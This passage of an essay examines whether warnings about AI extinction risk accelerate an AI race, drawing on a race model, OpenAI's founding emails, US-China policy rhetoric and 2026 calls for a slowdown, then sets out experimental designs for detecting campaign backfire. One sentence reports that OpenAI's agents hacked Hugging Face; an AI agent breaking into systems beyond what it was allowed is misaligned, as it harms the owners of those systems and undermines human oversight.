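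More teams and more information both make the race more dangerous here. Enmity (*e*) also has a large effect. If it falls to 0.5, the three risks for three teams fall to 0%, 25% and 32%. In one case, adding teams can reduce the danger. This happens when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

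In the model, a warning that inspires someone to start a company increases the number of teams, and one that portrays a rival as a future dictator increases enmity. But the model's teams already know that they could cause a disaster, so it can't represent a warning that alerts a reckless company to the danger. It also doesn't include a government that could make every team slow down, as many campaigns want governments to do.

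### The people who feared AI and built it anyway

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the full post, reproduced in Smoking Robot (2023), he said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (digitalwalaindia, 2023) notes that this suggestion could be read as trolling. Yudkowsky was by then a fierce critic of OpenAI, and it suited Altman to give him some of the responsibility for the company.

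The claim about DeepMind has some basis. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky helped start. This shows that people worried about AGI knew potential investors, but not that fear persuaded Thiel to invest.

The evidence about OpenAI is much better, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made private emails from the time public. On 25 May 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, Altman told Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" stop itself from developing AI, according to *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

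Musk agreed, and in November he decided to be openly involved. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field) quotes his reasoning that if AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief". When he testified in April 2026, he traced OpenAI to a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk had worried Page wasn't taking the risks seriously, and that Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk had an interest in telling the court that OpenAI began as a safety project, but his emails from 2015 support this.

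In January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI's launch, someone whose name the court redacted wrote to Musk that the company's plan to publish its AI research openly could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that the company could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and neither he nor Musk suggested staying out of the race.

Musk then argued for going faster because he feared a rival. In February 2016 Greg Brockman asked how much OpenAI should pay new researchers. Musk told him to go higher, saying that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI would certainly fail against Google without "immediate and dramatic action". His main fear in these emails was that Hassabis would succeed and control the result. In the model, this is enmity, which makes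 teams cut corners even if they all understand the risk of disaster.

The same fear soon divided the founders. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his concern about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", but that the structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator too. Musk left the board in 2018, and that December he wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis", according to The Tech Emails Files.

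In early 2023 Musk became alarmed about AI again and began planning another company. In *AI #2*, the blogger thezvi begged him not to. Musk started xAI that March, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he agreed that xAI's for-profit form created some safety risk. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury found he had sued too late, so the verdict is weak evidence about why anyone founded OpenAI.

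Anthropic began in a similar way. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers alarmed by the company's pace left to found Anthropic, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Many people there still hold the original fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He said in the same post that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

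### Would they have raced without the warnings?

Companies didn't need to fear AI to join the race. When Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's worries about AI "hysterical" in 2016, his company, now called Meta, was already running a large AI laboratory. Google also had obvious commercial reasons to develop AI, whatever its founders thought about digital life.

Better and cheaper computing was drawing researchers in at the same time. In a July 2017 memo, which OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, Sutskever argued that the oldest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had needed only modern hardware. He expected that hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. He wanted to increase OpenAI's cluster from 600 to 5,000 graphics chips, for at most $12 million up front, and thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. A scientist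 who believed this would have had good reason to build AGI even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

Safety and profit motives are also hard to separate in practice. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that one of the company's moves would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to an email quoted by Willison (2026). Having fewer competitors would reduce the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it would also make OpenAI more money.

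LessWrong commenters who read the emails disagree about how much Musk's fear mattered. One argues that OpenAI would never have launched without Musk's support, and that he gave it because he feared Page would control AGI. Another thinks that if Musk hadn't been worried about Page, he would have found some other fault with his competitors, because people like him want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it better than anyone else.

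The second reader may be right about Musk, but that doesn't make the warnings irrelevant. He could have put his money into many things, and somebody first had to convince him that AI was the most important. Warnings probably changed who entered the race and how early, though the race would have happened eventually anyway. An earlier start matters if safety research needs time to catch up.

### Persuading founders and persuading the public

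None of this began with a mass campaign. The podcast *The Scouts* describes a 2015 gathering meant to involve the AI community in a conversation about risk. It brought together hopeful AI builders, including Hassabis and Sutskever, and worried people such as Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares. A few people there had the money and skill to start a laboratory, but hardly anyone who watches a film about AI risk in a cinema does.

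Musk, whose private fears had helped to create OpenAI, tried public persuasion too. In July 2017 he urged American governors to regulate AI, but his warning had no comparable effect on regulation. Less than a week before he spoke, he had received Sutskever's memo, which recommended that OpenAI "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Gregory tells the story in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* as an example of the most worried people speeding up AI development while everyone else ignored them.

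So the history of OpenAI is good evidence that private persuasion can backfire, but poor evidence about campaigns aimed at voters. A campaign's messages can still reach a potential founder, but a new company matters less now than in 2015, because several well-funded laboratories already compete and joining them costs billions. Campaigners have more reason to worry about their private briefings, especially if they tell an official or investor that a particular rival is about to gain control of the world.

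### Where the argument about China came from

American officials began to fear losing an AI race in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer describes how companies used this fear. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited the same rivalry to argue for a larger defence budget. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. These arguments work equally well on people who have never heard that AI might cause extinction.

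Altman's argument depended more on AGI. In 2017, according to New Yorker reporting cited by Transformer, he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

Warnings had more influence under President Biden. After the release of ChatGPT, some of his senior officials became convinced that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. People who worried about existential risk had helped spread these ideas in Washington. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on catastrophic risks, funded RAND and another research centre that shaped the administration's thinking. (Under its new name, the foundation is also Transformer's main funder.) These ideas are an argument for racing unless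 they are combined with the claim that nobody could control AGI.

The administration's best-known response was to restrict China's access to advanced chips. It introduced these controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so later alarm about AGI can't have caused them, though it may have strengthened support for them. The controls were also meant to slow a rival rather than speed up development at home, so in principle they could give the leading country more time to be careful.

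Officials evidently don't need to believe that AGI is close to want an AI race. Several in the Trump administration reject that idea, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called it "a distraction". Yet the administration's 2025 plan aimed for "global dominance" in AI by removing regulation and getting other countries to adopt American technology.

It's less clear that China is in the same race. Transformer reports that China's main national AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy, although some Chinese companies want to build AGI. If Americans speed up because they imagine that China is racing to build superintelligence, they may eventually provoke it into doing so.

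### "We can't pause"

On 8 September 2026, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters".

Coxon's warning can't explain this, because Bessent had been making similar arguments for months. In April he praised Anthropic's Mythos, a model that excels at finding software security flaws, as a step that would keep America ahead of China. *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (The Star, 2026) reports that he estimated the American lead at three to six months. In June he said that the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

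A different sort of warning, from banks, did influence Bessent. They told the government that advanced models could expose critical infrastructure to attack, including the systems they use to send each other money. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that he then sought a more active role in AI policy. He took the danger seriously and still wanted America to stay ahead. His praise for Mythos also shows how evidence of danger can serve as evidence of strength, since a model that can break into critical systems reassures the country that has it, even though the same model would frighten that country if a rival had it.

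But Bessent also said in May that American and Chinese delegations in Beijing were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He thought China was interested because America had the lead. In September, his stated objection to a pause was that China wouldn't pause. A verified agreement between the two countries would answer that objection, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted dominance for its own sake. The phrase "nothing else matters" leaves it unclear how much of the lead Bessent would give up for safety.

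### When the builders asked for a slowdown

In 2026, as warnings about AI grew louder, many of the people closest to the technology began to support slowing it down. If warnings mainly encouraged racing, these people should have become keener to race. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies later signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the American government to support an international framework for slowing AI down. Altman said he had discussed the need for slower development with the White House and that OpenAI had helped with the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

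The signatories said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Armstrong and colleagues model the same situation, in which teams cut corners even though they understand the danger. Asking an outsider to restrain every team at once is a consistent response to that situation.

However, a company risks little by talking about slowing down. New York legislator Alex Bores accused AI companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what they ask for in public, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states. The employees' signatures are more convincing than their employers' statements, because most employees have less to gain from appearing responsible.

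Warnings also don't fully explain the change, which Axios attributes largely to a series of alarming events. Mythos found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, which prompted the Trump administration to take a much larger role in overseeing the industry. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Then OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused some of its own model training. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

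People had been warning about AI for a decade without getting a comparable response. But the hack alone didn't determine how people would respond. They could have fixed the test environment and carried on, or tried harder to beat China. More than 1,200 insiders instead asked for international limits, which campaigners had been proposing for years.

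## How could a campaign detect that it is backfiring?

A campaign can detect most kinds of backfire by showing its message to some randomly chosen people and withholding it from others. To detect a small effect, it needs thousands of people in each group. It also has to ask them whether they support racing to build AI, feel fatalistic about the risk or dismiss it, as well as how concerned they are. Surveys can't detect whether a campaign has pushed one president or chief executive in the wrong direction, so campaigners have to look for that kind of harm in documents and interviews.

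### Imagining the harm first

Evaluators tend to look for the benefits they expect. Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2014) argue in *'Dark logic'* that researchers neglect the harmful effects of public health programmes, although some well-meant programmes have done serious harm. One example is a youth work programme that was meant to reduce teenage pregnancy but appeared to increase it. They recommend that evaluators draw on theory, similar programmes and people who know the local setting to write a "dark logic model", a step-by-step account of how a programme might do harm.

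A film about superintelligence might backfire if a viewer learns that AI will be immensely powerful, forgets the argument that nobody could control it, hears on the news that a Chinese company is close behind, and decides that America should speed up. A dark logic model lays out these steps so that the campaign can write a survey question about each one.

Focus groups can reveal steps that campaigners have missed. In Engagious' groups, for example, some participants doubted that China would show restraint. Campaigners should also ask a critic to add to the list, because a campaign that writes it alone can easily omit the most embarrassing items. *Evaluating unintended consequences* points out that the people involved in an evaluation may disagree about what it should cover.

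### A test before release

The simplest test takes place before the campaign launches. Researchers recruit people who resemble the intended audience, show the campaign's film to a randomly chosen half, and then ask everyone the same questions.

The control group should watch something too, so that both groups spend the same time on the survey and get equally bored. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered an experiment that does this. Some participants watch a video about how technology can replace workers or make them more productive, while the control group watches one about the Coase theorem, an unrelated idea in economics. The registration also lists the outcomes in advance, including views on AI regulation and whether people opt in to learning new skills.

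Researchers evaluating an AI risk campaign should at least measure concern about AI, support for the policy the campaign wants, and trust in the campaigners. They should also ask people whether the country should speed up AI development, whether a joint effort could reduce the danger, and whether warnings about AI are exaggerated. For each outcome, they should write down beforehand which direction would count as harm and how much of it would be too much.

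The campaign should invite all participants back a few weeks later. The first effect may have faded by then, or people may have become gloomier because they've forgotten what they could do about the danger.

### Measuring what people do

Concern and willingness are easy to measure, so most studies measure only those. For example, Social Change Lab's preregistered trial of March 2026, with 3,467 British adults, measured "willingness to act", according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) warns that effects on attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour, and shows how to measure behaviour directly. After a conversation with an AI model about a real British petition, participants said whether they wanted to sign it. Those who agreed could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address,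 and accept updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

An AI campaign could offer a letter to a legislator in the same way, as long as it makes the same offer to the control group. The letter should be blank or come in several versions, so that researchers can count letters against the campaign's goal as well as letters for it. If the only version supports a treaty, someone whom the film has persuaded to support racing will decline to send it, and the researchers will mistake that person for someone who doesn't care.

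Even when a campaign measures actual behaviour, the same message can reduce one action and increase another. LSE's *New evidence suggests that going negative does not motivate political action* (2019) describes an earlier field experiment in which a negative message made people less likely than a positive one did to send a postcard to the president, but increased donations to a political organisation. A campaign asking people to write letters should therefore count letters, even though donations are easier to track.

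### A field experiment to copy

The best model for testing an AI campaign is an email experiment on climate change, because it measured a real political action and found harm that a survey of concern would have missed. In May 2016, for *When Does Self-Interest Motivate Political Engagement?*, Levine and Kline worked with an environmental organisation to email 100,708 women over 30 from a list of people interested in good causes. Everyone received an appeal to sign a petition for clean energy policies. For a randomly chosen third, the email also said that climate change would harm public health, and for another third it described the health benefits of clean energy instead.

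| Email | People emailed | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard appeal | 33,565 | 321 | 0.96% |
| Appeal plus harm to health | 33,589 | 269 | 0.80% |
| Appeal plus benefits to health | 33,554 | 366 | 1.09% |

The passage about harm reduced the number of petition signatures by about a sixth (p = 0.03). The partner organisation had predicted an increase. Because of that disagreement, the researchers used two-sided tests, which can detect a change in either direction.

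Levine and Kline then tried similar messages on 526 people in an online survey. Among people who had recently had a health emergency, or whose family had, the passage about harm seemed to raise concern about climate change (p = 0.08). But 18.2% of those who read it joined a climate group's mailing list, compared with 34.9% of those who read the standard message. Levine and Kline think the passage reminded these people of their own troubles and made them feel they had no time or energy to spare. Fear is a less likely explanation, since the passage did not make them more anxious.

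That part of the evidence is weak because each percentage comes from roughly 70 people, so the gap amounts to about a dozen sign-ups. The email result is stronger but still uncertain, since the true loss of signatures could be between about 2% and 29%. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) supports it with two other email experiments by the same researchers, which included 101,451 people in total. A passage about threats to people's health reduced signatures by 13%, and one about threats to their food reduced them by 15%.

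Other researchers have not found that negative messages generally put people off. *Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?* reports four field experiments, three of which used phone calls asking people to contact elected officials, and found little sign that negative messages did better than positive ones. But a comparison between two messages, like Seismic's ranking, can't reveal a backfire. *Loss-Framed Arguments Can Stifle Political Activism* (Levine and Kline, 2019), the published version of the email experiment, also emphasises the contrast between losses and gains, but the important comparison for detecting a backfire is with the standard appeal.

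Americans ranked job losses as the strongest reason to act on AI, but if Levine and Kline's explanation is right, a message about job losses might discourage unemployed readers from acting by reminding them of problems that leave no time for politics. A campaign could test this by adding a paragraph about jobs to half of its emails and a paragraph about extinction to a quarter, leaving the rest unchanged.

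### How many people does a test need?

Researchers can calculate the size of a test with a standard formula. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the share of people who would give a certain answer without the campaign, and δ is the smallest change the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a change of δ. If half the public already wants to speed up AI development and the researchers want to detect a change of two percentage points, n is 2 × 7.84 × 0.25/0.0004, or 9,800 people per group.

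| Smallest change to detect, from 50% | People per group | 95% margin on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 | ±7.0 points |
| 5 points | 1,568 | ±3.5 points |
| 3 points | 4,356 | ±2.1 points |
| 2 points | 9,800 | ±1.4 points |

To detect a change half as large, you need four times as many people. Few message tests come close to the bottom row. Bottan and Preuss planned 250 people per main group, which gives a margin of almost nine percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and they left the field for the smallest detectable effect blank in their public registration. Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment on extinction headlines had about 1,200 people per group, which gives a margin of four points.

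Detecting a change in a rare action takes even larger groups. A campaign would have to email about 39,000 people per group to detect a fall from 1% to 0.8% in the share who sign a petition. Levine and Kline had slightly fewer people per group, and their test had only a modest chance of detecting the effect they found. Statistically significant results from tests like that usually exaggerate the true effect, which is a reason to expect the true loss to be smaller than one signature in six.

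ControlAI's mailing list of more than 200,000 people is large enough for such a test. Splitting it in half would let ControlAI detect a change from 1% to about 0.88%. The result would apply only to people who had already joined a list about AI risk. Several campaigns could share the cost of a large test on the general public, since all of them would want to know whether extinction warnings increase support for racing.

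### The largest harm a campaign will accept

Suppose a campaign shows its film to 500 people and compares them with 500 who haven't seen it. If support for racing is 50% in both groups, the campaign still can't conclude that the film does not backfire, because the 95% margin of error on the difference is about six points either way. The result is consistent with the film having lowered support for racing by six points or raised it by six.

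A null result is reassuring only if the test was precise enough to rule out the feared harm. Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than an established one. They use a non-inferiority test, in which they decide in advance on the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, then check whether the whole confidence interval stays within that limit.

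The next table shows invented results for a campaign that has decided to accept at most a three-point rise in support for racing.

| People per group | Change in support for racing | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +1 | −5 to +7 | The harm could be well above the limit |
| 9,800 | +1 | −0.4 to +2.4 | Any harm is within the limit |
| 9,800 | +2 | +0.6 to +3.4 | The film does harm, perhaps more than the limit |
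| 40,000 | +1 | +0.3 to +1.7 | The film does harm, but less than the limit |

The campaign should release the film after the second or fourth result, even though the film certainly raises support for racing, because it might also raise support for a treaty by five points. The first result has the same central estimate, but the campaign would learn almost nothing from it.

The sample size formula also works here, with δ as the distance between the true effect and the limit. If the film has no effect on support for racing and the limit is three points, the campaign needs 4,356 people per group. If the film raises support by one point, the distance is two points and the campaign needs 9,800 people per group.

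There is no formula for setting the limit. A campaign for a treaty between America and China has good reason to set a very low limit for racing, while a campaign for child safety laws can set a higher one. Campaigners must choose the limit before they see any results, because afterwards they will be tempted to choose one that their film stayed within.

### How a good test can still mislead

People who have just watched a film about AI risk can guess what the researchers hope to hear. Many will politely say they are more concerned, which could hide a backfire. *“Outside Lobbying” over the Airwaves* (2021) describes a way to avoid this problem. The researchers randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of television adverts about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people, and invited them to surveys that seemed unrelated to the adverts. They surveyed some voters while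 the adverts were running, some a day after they stopped and some three days after. Voters remembered the adverts, but three of the four adverts barely changed opinions, and the effect of the fourth disappeared within a day. Questioning people straight after a single viewing would not have shown how quickly the effect faded.

Testing many subgroups can also produce false results. If a film has no effect on anybody and researchers check 20 separate groups of viewers, there is about a 40% chance that at least one group will show a "significant" harmful effect. Testing many outcomes creates the same problem. Brodeur and colleagues tested messages about AI and the environment, and compared the effect of having a scientist or a journalist deliver them. The choice of messenger made a significant difference to one outcome out of many, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge. That result is easy to dismiss,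 but a campaign that found one alarming result among young Republican women might well rewrite its film.

Researchers can make subgroup results more reliable by naming a few subgroups in advance, with reasons, and demanding stronger evidence for effects in any others. People who already feel powerless and people who work in AI are obvious choices. Detecting an effect in a subgroup takes as many people from that subgroup as a whole test would need to detect an effect of the same size. If one viewer in ten feels powerless, detecting a two-point harm among them takes about 98,000 people in each group being compared, unless the researchers recruit extra people who feel powerless.

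Some tests cannot reveal harm because researchers set them up to detect change only in the expected direction. Brodeur and colleagues used these one-sided tests for their main predictions. Any change in the other direction, however large, counts as a failure to find an effect. One-sided tests are reasonable when harm is nearly impossible, but they are unsuitable for detecting it.

Selective dropout can make a harmful campaign look successful. In a hypothetical example, a film lowers support for a treaty by four points, but some of the people it annoys close the survey before they reach the question about the treaty.

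| | Control group | People who see the film |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would support a treaty | 500 | 460 |
| Opponents who quit early | 0 | 120 |
| People who answer | 1,000 | 880 |
| Support among those who answer | 50% | 52% |

The film seems to have raised support by two points, but 12% of its viewers left the study and nobody in the control group did, which is a warning sign. Researchers should report how many people quit in each group, then work out the worst and best cases. Here, support among everyone assigned to the film would be 46% if all those who left opposed the treaty and 58% if they all supported it, compared with 50% in the control group. The film therefore changed support by somewhere between −4 and +8 points, before allowing for chance.

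Levine and Kline avoided this problem by counting signatures among everyone they had emailed, so a person who deleted the email in disgust counted as not signing.

### Advertising in randomly chosen towns

A test before release cannot show how a campaign works once newspapers, opponents and friends have responded to it. Campaigners can find that out by choosing at random where to advertise.

In 2013, the American anti-smoking campaign "Tips From Former Smokers" ran extra adverts in randomly chosen television markets (Davis, Shafer and colleagues, 2016, *Does Digital Video Advertising Increase Population-Level Reach of Multimedia Campaigns?*). The researchers left out the 20 largest of the country's 210 markets because extra advertising there was too expensive. They sorted the other 190 into groups with similar income, education and ethnic make-up, then randomly chose 67 to receive the extra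 adverts. An average viewer could expect to see about 24 adverts in a chosen market, compared with about 8 in an ordinary one.

In the markets chosen for extra anti-smoking adverts, 38.8% of smokers tried to quit, compared with 34.9% elsewhere. Because the adverts ran everywhere, this comparison shows the effect of extra advertising and is weaker evidence of what would have happened with no campaign. A new AI campaign could get better evidence by leaving some towns without adverts at first.

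The researchers also tested extra online adverts, but in only three cities (Tampa, Cleveland and Sacramento), which they chose partly for cost. With so few cities, a local event in one of them could easily distort the result. MIRI's plan to advertise outdoors in New York would be an even weaker test, because a single city has no comparison group. MIRI could measure the effect of its film more reliably by drawing lots to decide which towns' cinemas show it first.

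An experiment that assigns whole towns to see a campaign or not needs more people than one that assigns individuals. People in the same town read the same local news and vote for the same politicians, so their answers resemble each other, and the two-hundredth interview in a town adds less information than the first. If m people are interviewed per town and the correlation between their answers is ρ (rho), the sample must be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. For 200 people per town and a correlation of only 0.01, that is 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99. A test that would need 9,800 people per group if it assigned individuals therefore needs about 29,300 per group, or 147 towns.

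| People surveyed per town | Sample must be larger by | Towns per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.49 times | 293 |
| 200 | 2.99 times | 147 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 times | 108 |

Interviewing five times as many people in each town reduces the number of towns needed by only 39 per group. The study needs at least 98 towns per group no matter how many people researchers interview, so it is usually better to spend money on more towns than on more interviews per town. No AI risk campaign is likely to pay for 58,800 interviews in 294 towns. Counting letters to legislators is much cheaper because it requires no interviews.

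*The Dose–Response Relationship Between Tobacco Education Advertising and Calls to Quitlines* (Davis, Alexander and colleagues, 2015) compared the amount of anti-smoking campaign advertising in each area with the number of calls from that area to a helpline. Extra advertising equivalent to every viewer seeing one more advert per week was associated with 89 more calls from a typical area code if the adverts displayed the helpline's number. The study relied on statistical adjustment to separate the adverts' effect from other causes. An AI campaign could instead choose at random which districts see its adverts, then ask sympathetic legislators how many letters about AI arrive from each district and what the letter writers request.

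### Staggered starts and repeated interviews

Campaigners who don't want to leave half the country without adverts can introduce them in a new group of towns each month, choosing the order at random, until every town has them. Each month until then, researchers compare the towns that already have adverts with those still waiting.

J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* describes an experiment conducted in January 2006 during Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign. Researchers randomised the start date and amount of television advertising in 18 media markets, and surveyed voters every day without mentioning the adverts. At full volume, the adverts improved Perry's standing by about six percentage points, but the effect was gone by the following week. Separate interviews five weeks later also found no effect.

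A campaign that measures opinion only while its adverts are running may see benefits or harm that will soon disappear. Staggering the start dates across towns can miss slower effects if the gaps are short. Desensitisation, for example, could take months to develop, and by then every town would have seen the adverts, leaving none for comparison. A campaign worried about slow harm should keep some towns waiting for most of a year.

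Interviewing the same people repeatedly, in a panel, makes any of these experiments more precise. Much of the difference between two people's answers existed before the campaign, and researchers can use earlier answers to remove it. If answers before and after a campaign have a correlation of 0.7, a test of individuals needs only about half as many people (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), or about 5,000 per group instead of 9,800.

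A panel can also show who changed their mind. If racing gains 300 supporters and loses 300, a survey of new people each time will show no change, but a panel will show that 600 people switched. The researchers can then check whether more of them moved towards racing in towns with adverts than in towns without.

Panel members who answer questions about extinction every month may start to follow news about AI, which makes the panel less and less like the public. Researchers can check for this by interviewing some new people in the last round, or by looking for the same result in a survey run by someone else. After years of relying on online panels, Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues (2019) used a separate national health survey in *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign* and again found that more advertising was associated with more attempts to quit smoking.

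### Messages that travel and memories that don't

Adverts in one town reach people in others, because commuters see posters and viewers share clips. This spillover usually makes effects look smaller. If a campaign raises support for an AI race by four points in towns with adverts and by one and a half points in towns without them, comparing the two groups shows an effect of only two and a half points. Researchers can reduce spillover by choosing towns that are far apart, and can estimate its size by asking people in the towns without adverts whether they recognise them.

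Some spillover is impossible to prevent. If the campaign angers a senator who then makes dismissing AI risk a party cause, voters in every town will hear about it. A comparison between towns will miss this harm, however large it is. Detecting harm through national politics requires the methods for studying decision-makers.

Asking people whether they recognise an advert is a useful way to check that it reached them, but a poor way to measure its effect. As with the anti-drug adverts, people who remember an advert may have differed from everyone else before they saw it. For example, a harmless campaign could seem to increase support for racing if the people who remember it are those who follow the contest with China. GAO notes that the anti-drug evaluators also had no survey from before the campaign.

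In a randomised experiment, researchers should compare everyone in the towns chosen for the campaign with everyone in the other towns, including people who never noticed the campaign. They should make this comparison the main result and use recall only to explain it. For example, if nobody in the chosen towns remembers the adverts, researchers can learn little about the message from a null effect.

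### When the audience is one minister

A campaign's most important effects may be on a few dozen people, but experiments can still help when those people are legislators. Magee concludes from a review of advocacy experiments that grassroots lobbying works and that small numbers of people can make a big difference. A campaign planning to brief 100 legislators could randomly choose 50 to brief in spring and brief the rest in autumn, then compare what the two groups say and sign over the summer. But with 50 in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points either way, so the comparison would detect only a very large effect.

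There is no control group for a single minister, so social scientists use process tracing. They write down the steps by which one event might have caused another and, for each one, look for evidence that would exist only if it had happened.

Suppose a campaign briefs a minister about superintelligence in March, and in May the minister announces a programme to build it before China does. If investigators find a draft of the programme from January, the briefing probably didn't cause it. A note written by an official after the briefing, saying that a technology this powerful must not belong to a rival, would be evidence that the campaign contributed. Investigators can estimate how strong that evidence is.

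Investigators could start with a 20% chance that the briefing caused the programme. They might estimate a 60% chance that the files would contain a note suggesting this link if it were real, and a 10% chance if it were not, since officials write such notes for other reasons too. Finding a note would raise the probability that the briefing caused the programme to (0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 60%. Searching all the files and finding none would lower it to 10%. These numbers are guesses, but writing them down makes investigators consider how likely the evidence would be if the briefing had not caused the programme.

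The method's main limitation is that the documents may come too late. The emails about OpenAI's founding, for example, became public years after campaigners could have done anything about it.

Campaigners usually have to rely on interviews, but ministers may flatter a visitor, misremember the order of events or invent a better reason for a decision. An interviewer should ask for the whole story of the decision before mentioning the campaign, speak separately to people with different interests, and check every date against documents. Someone outside the campaign should do the interviewing, since few advisers will tell campaigners that a briefing made things worse.

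A campaign could also have an independent pollster ask legislative staff, before and after a round of briefings, what, if anything, their country should do about advanced AI. Staff write the briefing notes, there are many more of them than there are legislators, and they have less reason to be diplomatic if the survey is anonymous. The question should be open, because a list of options that includes "beat China" might give them the idea. *Understanding the unintended consequences of public health policies* likewise draws on the views of policymakers as well as evaluators.

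The easiest check is for the campaigner to end every meeting by asking the adviser to sum up the argument in a sentence or two. If advisers keep saying that superintelligence will be immensely powerful but leave out that nobody could control it, the campaign should change its briefing before anyone announces a programme.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Campaigners who have spent months on a film will find reasons to doubt a bad result unless they agreed beforehand what would count as one. A stopping rule should name the measure, the limit and the person who decides, and that person should not have made the film.

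The rule also has to allow for repeated checks. If a campaign with no effect checks its data five times as they accumulate, and stops at the first result significant at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. A simple correction is to require significance at the 1% level at each check.

A campaign that reaches one of the limits below does not have to end. It can withdraw one advert, add a remedy or drop a line about China, then test the new version. The limits are examples, and each campaign should set its own.

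| Kind of backfire | Measure | Design | Rule for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public becomes keener on racing | Share who want their country to speed up AI development, with and without a mention of China | Randomised test before release, then randomly chosen towns | Hold the message back unless the 95% interval rules out a rise of more than 3 points |
| Fatalism | Share who say that a joint effort would not reduce the risk at all | Randomised test with a follow-up a month later | Rewrite the remedy and test again unless the follow-up rules out a rise of more than 3 points |
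| Dismissal of the danger | Share who call warnings about AI exaggerated | Randomised test that reports everyone who quits | Withdraw the message if dismissal rises significantly, or if the worst case for people who quit exceeds the limit |
| Dismissal of the campaigners | Trust in the campaign, measured before and after | Panel in towns with staggered starts | Change the messenger if trust falls significantly more in towns with adverts |
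| Less political action | Letters to legislators, for and against the campaign's goal | Emails with and without the warning, or letters counted by district | Stop sending the warning if it significantly reduces letters in favour or increases letters against |
| Decision-makers start racing | Dated documents, votes and staff members' accounts of briefings | Process tracing, staff surveys and briefings in random order | Pause briefings if two independent sources link one to a decision to speed up |
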